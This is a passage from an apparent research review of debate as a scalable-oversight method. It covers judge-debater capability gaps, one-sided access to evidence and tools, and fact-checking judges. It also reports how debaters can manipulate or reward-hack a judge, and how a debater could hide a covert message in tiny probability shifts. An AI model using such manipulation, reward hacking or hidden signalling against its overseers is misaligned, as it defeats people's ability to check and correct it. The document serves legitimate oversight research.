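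When the judge sees everything, its own reasoning can be the main source of error. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts on logic problems and traced 11 to logical mistakes by the judge. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use that information. A stronger honest debater would not necessarily have changed those verdicts.

The correct-answer advantage may also depend on what the debater thinks is correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' existing positions on subjective questions and then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already held, although judges comparing individual arguments tended to give higher ratings to arguments for positions the models did not hold. If factual debates work the same way, a strong debater arguing for the wrong answer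 would be at less of a disadvantage if it believed that answer than if it knew it was lying.

### A 400-point gap between judge and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a contest between a supervisor and a stronger system. In their debate game, the supervisor is the judge and the stronger system plays the debaters. They tested every combination of judge model and debater model, which varied the gap in ability between judge and debaters, but no debate matched a weak debater against a strong one.

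One study rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, then compared both ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at causing wrong verdicts. Two other tasks showed a similar pattern. On a fourth, neither rating changed much with general ability.

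Engels and colleagues consider the flat debater rating a natural result of adversarial debate. If both debaters improve, their gains can cancel out. This cancellation would not protect an honest debater that stays the same while its opponent improves.

They then used the fitted ratings to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For example, two steps that each have a 72% chance of success give the whole chain a 52% chance. For the debate game, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success when the final system is 400 general Elo points above the first supervisor, and a lower chance for larger gaps.

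This estimate leaves out the gap between the debaters. It also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### When a critic helps the judge

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used more recent models to study when a critic improves a weaker judge's verdict. The prover and critic were always the same model, so the study varied the gap between them and the judge. But it also measured how good the critic has to be, which matters when considering a critic that uses less compute.

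The prover wrote a solution, and the critic said whether it agreed. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge saw the same solution but heard only from the prover.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a grid of coloured squares. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are correct. The table shows how much debate improved this 0-to-100 score over consultancy. It also shows how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

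| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
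| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the judge gap, at least when measured by problem-solving, does not explain the difference. The first and fourth pairings both have gaps of about nine percentage points, but debate helped only the first.

The successful pairings differed from the others in two ways. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones only in the first three pairings. The judges in the successful pairings also treated the critic's objections as claims to check. If the critic said that a program failed on a particular input, for instance, the judge could trace what the program would do. The other judges tended to summarise the objections, and they checked less of the work themselves once a critic was present.

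Debate helped mostly by leading the judge to reject more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected changed little. This is useful for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the reasoning that produced it.

In a follow-up test, Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pairing with the same model as the debaters. The judge's score in consultancy rose from 69 to 81, while its score in debate stayed at about 83. The gain from debate fell from 14 points to 3 because the new judge could find more of the errors alone. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also raised its consultancy score and cut the gain to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate.

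A further experiment tested whether debate helped only because it used more compute. For the two Qwen pairings, the judge heard from two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. This made no significant difference in the larger pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points in the smaller one, so extra advocacy did not substitute for a critic.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score at classifying solutions. If this holds when the critic is weaker than the prover, the judge's verdict would be about as reliable as the critic's. A weaker critic could then still help if it was better than the judge at recognising errors in that prover's work. A critic that helps with one prover might not help with a stronger one, whose errors may be subtler.

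Nobody has yet confirmed this prediction by changing the critic while keeping the prover and judge the same. The original pattern comes from only five pairings, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the study cannot show how much each one matters.

### Whether rebuttals make a difference

Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, although a gap between debaters might be expected to matter most there, since a stronger debater can expose mistakes and answer objections that a weaker one cannot. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases.

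Additional rounds also failed to help in other tests of debate without further training. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that one round worked as well as three. In Khan and colleagues' reading task, strong judges gained nothing from additional rounds, and weak judges became less accurate after the second round. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also found that judges did as well with one turn as with two, even though debaters with only one turn could not respond to each other.

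One explanation is that current models rebut poorly, or that judges make poor use of rebuttals. Either way, the lopsided tournament results may mostly reflect differences in how well the debaters chose and presented their initial evidence. Models that learn to rebut well could create a different kind of gap.

Training can also make rebuttals more useful. In a 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues trained a model in three setups, in which the judge saw a solution alone, a solution and a critique, or a solution, a critique and the solver's reply. With a deliberately weakened judge, each additional turn improved the trained model's accuracy. Accuracy with the reply nearly matched what a stronger judge achieved with a critique but no reply. The experiment varied only the judge gap.

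### The missing comparison

Newer studies still vary the judge more than the gap between debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides, and the judge gaps were largest for humans and open-source models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared strong and weak models as debaters on claims about COVID and climate change, and found that verdicts depended on the models' strength and on who spoke first.

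A direct test would keep the judge and questions the same and compare four kinds of debate: two strong debaters, two weak ones, a strong honest debater against a weak liar, and a weak honest debater against a strong liar. Reporting the last two separately would show how much harm the gap in strength does when it favours the liar, and how much of that harm is offset when it favours the honest debater. Khan and colleagues had the debaters in every match argue both sides, so separating their verdicts by side would give a first version of this comparison without any new debates. Testing current models would require a new experiment, preferably one that varies sampling or thinking time within a single model, so that differences in knowledge do not obscure the effect of compute.

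## Experiments in which evidence or tools are held unequally

Unequal evidence should be easier to study than unequal skill, because an experimenter only has to decide who may read a document. Researchers have often done this, but almost always to keep the document from the judge. The usual name for the design, information-asymmetric debate, can therefore mislead. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines it as a debate in which both debaters read the source text and the judge sees only the transcript, so the asymmetry is between the judge and the debaters, not between the two debaters.

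### The hidden-passage design

Michael and colleagues used this design with human debaters and questions about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters each. They chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge does little to help a judge who hasn't read them. In 91% of debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer.

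Hiding the text also seems to have mattered for AI debates at the time. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate before Claude 2, a less capable judge from which no text was hidden, the debate did not make the judge's verdicts more accurate.

In the human experiment, 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

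Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They could realistically have reached at most about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer. Debates were also shorter than consultancies (2.7 rounds on average against 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%).

### What a verified quote proves

The software highlighted every quotation that matched the story word for word, so judges knew the words were genuine, but not what came before or after them or which passages the debater had left out. In one round, the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story.

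*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a transcript in which a genuine quote doesn't settle the question. The debaters disagree about whether a family is travelling to colonise planets as missionaries or to make money. The debater defending the second answer quotes the grandfather boasting that he made a hundred million dollars. Its opponent replies that the grandfather is airing a personal grievance, not explaining the trip. A debater who hadn't read the story could also have questioned that inference, but couldn't have quoted a passage that gave the real reason.

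Judges also learn from what an opponent leaves unchallenged. Michael and colleagues found that a lone consultant quoted more of the story per round than two debaters combined (402 characters versus 362), but judges did worse with the consultant. The researchers suggest that judges distrust a consultant's unsupported claims, so the consultant has to rely on quotes. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent can't refute it.

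That inference is sound only if the opponent has read the story. Otherwise, the opponent may leave a false claim unchallenged because it doesn't know the claim is false.

### When only one side has the evidence

Consultancy is the extreme case of one-sided access, since the only person arguing is also the only one who has read the text. In the same experiment, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Consultants argued for each side about half the time, and judges were right 74% of the time overall, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Debate judges were right 84% of the time, so an honest consultant led to accuracy about 4 percentage points higher than debate, and a dishonest one to accuracy 24 points lower.

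Dishonest consultants succeeded largely by withholding evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from the consultant. Careful questioning sometimes drew the evidence out, but judges had to guess what to ask about. Michael and colleagues expect evidence to be harder to get when it is spread over more material or the expert is better at hiding it.

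An honest debater with access to the evidence can still lose. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had read the story but failed to use important evidence from it.

GPT-4 was much less effective than the human consultants at convincing judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. This probably reflects how poorly a 2023 model defended false answers, since more persuasive AI consultants later made judges less accurate.

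The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* were 68 people with some knowledge of their own, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o acted as debaters or consultant and could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but barely changed with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

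The small average change in consultancy hides two large effects that cancel out. Combining the published results according to whether the consultant was right gives:

| Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The judges' own knowledge only partly protected them from being misled. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the correct answer and the consultant argued against it. The judge ended with the wrong answer in about half of these sessions.

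*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people on claims about unfamiliar technologies, without giving debaters or advisers a hidden source text. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, produced no significant change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

### Two advisers who never see each other's case

Consultancy removes both the evidence for the other answer and any reply to the consultant. To separate these effects, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. Only the debaters and consultants, which were trained versions of the small model Llama 3 8B, had access to the story. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo.

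| Condition | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without seeing each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Debate outperformed single consultancy by nine percentage points. Double consultancy outperformed it by seven, although neither adviser could answer the other, so rebuttal can account for little of debate's advantage here. The remaining two points may have another cause, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not.

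Most of the benefit in this experiment came from showing the judge a case for each answer, and both advisers could draw on the story to make theirs. A debater without the story can still look for gaps in its opponent's reasoning, but it can't quote the passages that support its own answer. If rebuttals add as little as they did here, the judge may do hardly better with such a debate than with a single consultant.

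The extra consultant that Elasky and colleagues added argued only for its own solution and brought no measurable benefit, so hearing the other answer defended seems to matter more than hearing a second voice.

An informed opponent may also affect how much evidence a debater learns to reveal. In the Llama experiment, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story at the end of training than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this decline was barely statistically significant. By the end, 98% of the material quoted in a consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

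Human consultants had quoted more than debaters, but their judges could ask for evidence, while the judge in the Llama experiment could not. A well-informed prover trained against a critic without documents might therefore reveal little, unless the judge can demand more evidence.

### Letting the judge check a few facts

Another way to compensate for missing evidence is to let the judge check some claims. An experiment from April 2026 tested this with descriptions of three fictional worlds, each about a page long. Both debaters, copies of Llama 3.3 70B, could read the description. The judge could not, but it could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the same model, whether the text supported a particular statement. The fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

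The experiment used the same 318 debate transcripts in every condition. Two judges, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, evaluated them with different limits on the number of checks. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
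| 20 | 0% (39 debates only) | not tested |

A few fact checks made both judges less accurate. The experimenter examined debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors arose because the fact-checker wrongly rejected an honest claim. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government paid, but not whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

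About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors came from checking a statement that was true but irrelevant to the question. The judge picked a statement by the dishonest debater, the fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge then treated this as support for the debater's conclusion.

A more careful fact-checker would prevent many errors of the first kind, but even a perfect one could not prevent the second, because a confirmed statement, like a verified quote, can be true without supporting the conclusion. An opponent who has read the text can point this out and direct the judge to the facts that matter, which a judge with two checks would otherwise have to identify alone.

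Without any checks, the 70B judge was wrong in only 6 of 318 debates, so checking could introduce far more errors than it could correct. Harder questions might give a different result. The perfect score with 20 checks is weak evidence that more checking solves the problem, because a judge with the 5.3% error rate seen with five checks would still have about a 12% chance of getting all 39 debates right.

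### Giving debaters a calculator

A debater can also have sole access to a tool. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested tool use on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had no calculator. Two Claude models argued both with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 argued only without one.

With scores converted to probabilities, the judge's belief in an agent in debate was about 0.7 higher when the agent had the correct answer than when it had a wrong one. In consultancy, the difference was only 0.14 to 0.18. A judge with no advice favoured the correct answer by 0.62, so judges did worse with a consultant than alone.

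These averages combine agents with and without calculators, so they do not show how much the calculator contributed, which may not have been much. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had a model invent the wrong answers and told it to avoid simple arithmetic slips, since debaters with calculators would rarely make them. The wrong answers instead contained mistakes such as reading "4 more than last time" the wrong way round. Every sum in such an answer can be correct, so checking the sums with a calculator would not expose the misreading.

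A better test would use a tool that could settle the dispute. The researchers suggest code execution, web search and formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof. For example, running a program on a disputed input could show which debater is right.

### An experiment where only one side has the documents

In *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent answer questions using passages retrieved from Wikipedia, while a challenger that could not see the passages answered from memory. They wanted to improve retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers a question. The two agents read each other's answers and could revise their own over three rounds, and a judge then chose between them. All the agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

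Giving every agent the passages lowered the accuracy of the final answers on all six sets of 500 questions. Accuracy fell from 28.8% to 22.0% on one set that required combining several facts, and from 60.8% to 57.4% on a set of trivia questions. On the other four, it fell by only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, or four to eight questions.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of many retrieved passages. If both agents read the same misleading passage, both may accept it, but a challenger that hasn't seen it can answer independently.

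In one of their examples, the question is whom the character Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. The agent with the documents first names Nina, a girlfriend, and the challenger names Jackie Burkhart from memory. Both answers are wrong. In its reply, the first agent points to a passage it had already read, in which Fez marries Laurie Forman, and the challenger accepts this answer.

An uninformed challenger can therefore help an honest agent notice its own mistake. But neither agent in this experiment had to defend an assigned answer, and the one with the documents had no reason to hide anything. The challenger accepted the other agent's account of a document it could not check. A challenger that agreed as readily with a dishonest prover would accept a false claim.

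### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have made two AI debaters argue for opposite answers while giving only one of them the documents, a search tool or the ability to run code. Block, Parker and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people, in which only the party who deserved to lose knew the fact that discredited his case. Heckett and Conitzer's evidence-count model suggests that the correct side will lose if it has found too little of its evidence, but nobody has tested this with AI debaters. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had already proposed extending its model to debaters who each receive their own imperfect observation of the world.

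The hidden-passage design would need only a small change. The judge would never see the text, and the experimenter would vary which debaters did:

| Who has the text | What the condition would measure |
|---|---|
| Both debaters | Accuracy in the standard design |
| Only the honest debater | How much exclusive access helps the truth |
| Only the dishonest debater | How much harm exclusive access can do |
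| Neither debater | How far the judge can get from plausibility alone |

Each question should appear in all four conditions, with the same debating model, judge and word limits. About 300 debates per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy. As in a test of unequal skill, the results for the two one-sided conditions need to stay separate.

A fifth condition, in which a dishonest consultant has the text and faces no opponent, would show whether an uninformed opponent is better than none. An uninformed opponent might expose contradictions or ask for a missing passage, but it might also do harm if the judge treats its failure to refute a claim as a sign that the claim is true. Telling the judge in half of the debates who has the text would show whether knowing this prevents that mistake.

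The texts would have to be new, because a debater that remembered a story from training would not really be uninformed. Michael and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had probably seen their stories in training, which did not matter when both debaters could read them anyway. Newly written fictional worlds would avoid this problem, and an experimenter could also divide the facts of one world between the debaters.

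The same four conditions could be applied to tools by varying which debater can run code on a disputed program. The judge should see the program's output in some debates and only the debater's description of it in others. Comparing the two kinds of debate would show how much of the advantage comes from finding the answer and how much from being the only debater who can describe the output.

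## Experiments in which a debater can exploit what it knows of the judge

Even if both debaters have the same documents and tools, one may know the judge better. It can then pick the framing, order and appeals that work on this judge, and these can help a false answer as much as a true one. Suppose a debater can defend its answer by stressing either cost or safety, and half of all judges care more about cost while the rest care more about safety. Stressing what the judge cares about more raises the debater's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and stressing the other lowers it by ten. A debater that knows the judge's preference can always get the ten-point increase, while one that has to guess gains nothing on average.

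A debater may know a particular judge's views, such as a distrust of nuclear power, or biases that most people share, such as mistaking a long answer for a thorough one. It may also have trained on thousands of verdicts from one judge model and picked up habits that lead that model to rule in its favor, even if nobody can say why they work.

### Biases that most people share

Asking more people can correct random mistakes, but not a mistake that most people make. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving treat systematic human error as a weak point for debate and discuss how a stronger protocol might partly offset it.

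Liu and colleagues used their detective puzzles to test whether a debater can benefit from such errors. They generated 68 debates from four short stories. In each debate, each side described the scene, argued that its suspect was guilty and gave a rebuttal. The judge read only these six speeches, not the story.

Four of the debates contained no manipulation. In each of the other 64, only one side used manipulation, and in half of these that side accused the true culprit. Its argument and rebuttal followed one of four styles: needless length, professional-sounding jargon, a logical fallacy, or anchoring, which here meant building the case around the facts the judge had heard first. The long-winded versions also contained one extra supporting reason, so their effect may not come from length alone.

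The opponent's speeches stayed the same as in the unmanipulated debate, so the opponent neither used the bias nor had a chance to point it out. The 8.6-point shift in verdicts is therefore the gain from manipulation that was one-sided and unanswered. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The four styles had effects of between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

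Judges were right about 51% of the time in both the manipulated and the unmanipulated debates, no better than guessing. The average stayed the same because the manipulation helped each side equally often. The published totals imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the manipulated side accused the culprit and about 43% when it accused the innocent suspect.

More accurate judges could lose more accuracy to this manipulation, which multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.4. If it had the same effect on a judge who is normally right 80% of the time, accuracy would be 85% when the honest debater used it and 74% when the dishonest one did. The average would be 79%, so a bias of this size does little harm if it helps each side equally often, but more if dishonest debaters use it more often.

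Neither confidence nor experience reliably protected judges from manipulation. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side. Experience of judging or taking part in debates made no reliable difference. Judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't. Judges who said they were familiar with the particular bias were just as likely to follow it.

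Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges. But much of this difference came from one story, in which the physical clue identified the thief. In the easiest story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

The order of the speeches may also have mattered. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story used only one order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across stories, so the difference could reflect how hard the stories were rather than the order.

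### What one judge already believes

Models adapt to a judge who is described to them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models moral and other subjective questions, and kept 145 that the models answered consistently. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model and let the model choose which side to argue. In one example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the side they had originally endorsed.

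The experiment doesn't show whether switching sides to please the imaginary judge helped the debaters win, because the model that judged the debates was told to be objective and did not play that character. Switching may even have lost them votes, since these models were more persuasive when they argued for their own positions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested judges who really held mistaken beliefs. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false claims about ten unfamiliar technologies and made each false claim fit a broader misconception. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is more likely to believe the false claim that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The policy actually restricted an existing market.

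The researchers collected verdicts from 507 people across five experiments. They recorded what the judges believed but did not tell the debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate experiment, so debate can correct people's mistakes when neither debater knows what those mistakes are.

A dishonest debater that knew about one of the judge's misconceptions could build its case on it, while an honest debater that didn't know might never address it. Researchers could test this with the same claims by telling neither debater, one debater or both what the judge believes.

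A debate may also leave the broader misconception in place, so a later debater could still exploit it. When the researchers followed a debate with a question about a different claim on the same technology, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

When AI judges were given no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so there were many correct verdicts that a misleading argument could overturn.

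Highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable in this study, unlike in the detective experiment. Confidence may be a better guide when neither side is deliberately manipulating the judge, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

None of these experiments measured how much a debater gains by tailoring its arguments to a real person. The manipulated speeches in the detective experiment were not personalised, and Liu and colleagues expect personalisation to create more opportunities for manipulation. AI systems can already persuade people better than professional canvassers and champion debaters, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026).

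### Training against one judge

A debater can learn to exploit a judge by training on its verdicts, even without a description of the judge. Training makes whatever wins votes more common, including behaviour that exploits the judge's errors. Exploiting those errors is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

In a 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues compared training a model with and without an opponent. Without one, the model wrote solutions and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rewarded those it accepted. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell, and the judge became worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

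In the debate runs, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge then voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not fall after its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures.

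Slower learning may explain part of this stability, because the solver may have needed longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

Debate also did better when the researchers used prompts to make the model misaligned. Training overcame those prompts and improved accuracy with and without a critic, but accuracy peaked higher with debate. When they weakened the judge further, the solver without a critic very quickly learned to exploit it, but the solver in debate did not.

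The solver and critic were the same model and trained against the same judge, so neither had a head start in learning its habits. The critic still dominated the early runs without a word limit by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless the rules restrain the players. Training with the correct answers could teach a model to write critiques that convinced the judge, but only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard to change. In these experiments, exploiting the judge's bias seems to have been easier to learn than persuading it of the truth.

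Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the reward hacking got worse. The model could already solve most of the problems, which came from an easier set, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to make it weaker. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so comparing them doesn't show why one critic protected the judge and the other exploited it.

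The solver-only runs come closest to showing what happens when one debater has learned the judge's habits and the other has not. They probably overstate the danger, because even a critic that had never trained with this judge could point out a calculation error. But if the critic caught only obvious errors, the solver could still exploit the judge with subtler ones.

### True claims, chosen and framed

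Debaters can manipulate a judge without lying. In the early human debates that Barnes and colleagues describe, debaters often gained control of the "narrative flow" and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments. When the researchers tried focusing each round on one narrow claim, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity, because it is hard to refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts in 250 characters.

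A debater can frame evidence strategically even if every claim is accurate and the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But that debater also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, so it chooses true evidence of danger that points to maintenance failures. The judge reaches the right verdict on safety but also forms an impression about blame, which nobody has debated.

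Holland and colleagues studied a mathematical version of this using the doubly-efficient protocol for variable human judgement. Bob can challenge the probability Alice states at any step, but the rules have to tolerate small errors because both sides are estimating.

Alice can use that tolerance to send a hidden message. She makes every probability slightly too high to signal "yes" or slightly too low to signal "no". For the procedures least sensitive to such errors, she can shift each probability by up to 1/2,400 and change her chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. The shift can't be detected at any single step, but its effect adds up over a long debate. Suppose every true probability is 0.5 and Alice shifts each by 0.0004. Someone who counts the recorded answers could then guess her message correctly about 79% of the time after a million steps and about 97% of the time after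 six million.

The proof measures how much information the transcript contains, not whether a human judge would notice it or change their mind. But it shows that a guarantee of correct verdicts doesn't limit everything else a debater communicates.

An equally capable opponent would not solve this problem under the original rules, because even if Bob noticed the pattern, each shift would be too small for him to win a challenge. Holland and colleagues suggest letting him challenge a consistent drift across many steps. With a window of 10,000 steps, the judge could detect shifts as small as 1/15,000, but would have to check the whole window instead of a single step.

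### Whether an opponent can expose the manipulation

One objection to debate is that every judge has weak points, and a strong enough debater will find them. Suppose a judge would misjudge 1 in 100 claims, and the honest debater's case depends on 50 claims. A dishonest critic that challenges one at random has a 1% chance of picking one the judge gets wrong. A critic that can predict the judge's mistakes can find such a claim in about 40% of debates.

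How serious this is depends partly on how capable debaters become and how well people can control them. In August 2026, Irving debated the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, partly about scalable oversight. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

The usual reply to the objection is that the opponent has a strong incentive to expose manipulation, and that exposing it is easier than making it work. The detective experiment offers some support for this reply. About 30% of judges in the manipulated debates correctly identified which side was using the bias. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

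However, the judges answered questions about bias only after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. Judges who reported bias were no better at finding the culprit, with 52% accuracy against 51% for the rest. In debates where neither side had used a manipulation, 49% of judges still reported biased behaviour, compared with 55% where one side had. If people see bias this readily, a dishonest debater could gain by falsely accusing an honest one of manipulation.

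How strong the opponent has to be depends on the type of manipulation. A much weaker debater can point out that a speech is padded or full of jargon, as long as it gets a turn to reply. In the two-speech format that Kenton and colleagues used, the solver cannot reply to the critique, so even a very capable solver could not object to the critique's length.

A habit that a debater learns by training against one judge is harder to expose. The opponent may need similar experience of that judge to recognise why a phrase wins votes, and must then persuade a judge that is already responding to it. The opponent could copy the habit instead, which might cancel the advantage but would give the judge no better reason to choose the right answer.

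The honest debater can also benefit from predicting the judge's mistakes. Suppose it can support each of its 50 claims in either of two ways, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each version. If the honest debater can predict these mistakes, it will choose the version that the judge gets right. Both versions of at least one claim will fail in only about 0.5% of debates, so even a critic that knows the judge perfectly will rarely find an opening. But if only the critic can predict the mistakes, the honest debater has to guess which version to use, and the critic again finds an opening in about 40% of debates. A panel of judges with different weaknesses could also make openings rarer.

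## Evidence from courts on unequal representation

In court, as in debate, a judge chooses between two opposed advocates, one of whom may have more money, experience or knowledge of the court. Court records cover more than a century of these cases, but they usually show only who won, and the parties helped decide which disputes reached a judge.

### Why repeat players come out ahead

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, divided the people and organisations that use courts into "repeat players", who go to court often, and "one-shotters", who rarely do. Insurance companies, prosecutors and finance companies are repeat players. A person injured in a car crash, a criminal defendant and a divorcing spouse are one-shotters. Galanter argued that repeat players would tend to win even if an impartial judge applied neutral rules. He offered this as conjecture but described specific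 ways it could happen.

A repeat player can prepare before any dispute begins, because it writes the standard contract and decides which records to keep. It also spreads the cost of expertise over many cases. Galanter cites Stewart Macaulay's study of lawsuits between car manufacturers and their dealers, in which a dealer's lawyer usually had no experience of the relevant statute, while the manufacturer's lawyers could improve the same basic brief in case after case. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a dispute it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its future conduct.

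Repeat players also get to know the officials. In one court that handled debt collection, the clerk scheduled cases so that one or two of the heaviest users appeared each day. He came to know these creditors and was more receptive to their side of the story than to the debtors'. Officials can also have good reason to trust a repeat player. The Solicitor General's office, which argues for the federal government in the US Supreme Court, was so reliably competent that justices reportedly turned to its briefs to grasp the main issues of a complicated case quickly.

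Having many cases makes it easier to take risks. An insurer can afford to lose any one claim, but an injured person who might lose everything at trial has good reason to accept a low offer. The insurer also has a reputation to protect, which makes its threat to go to trial more believable.

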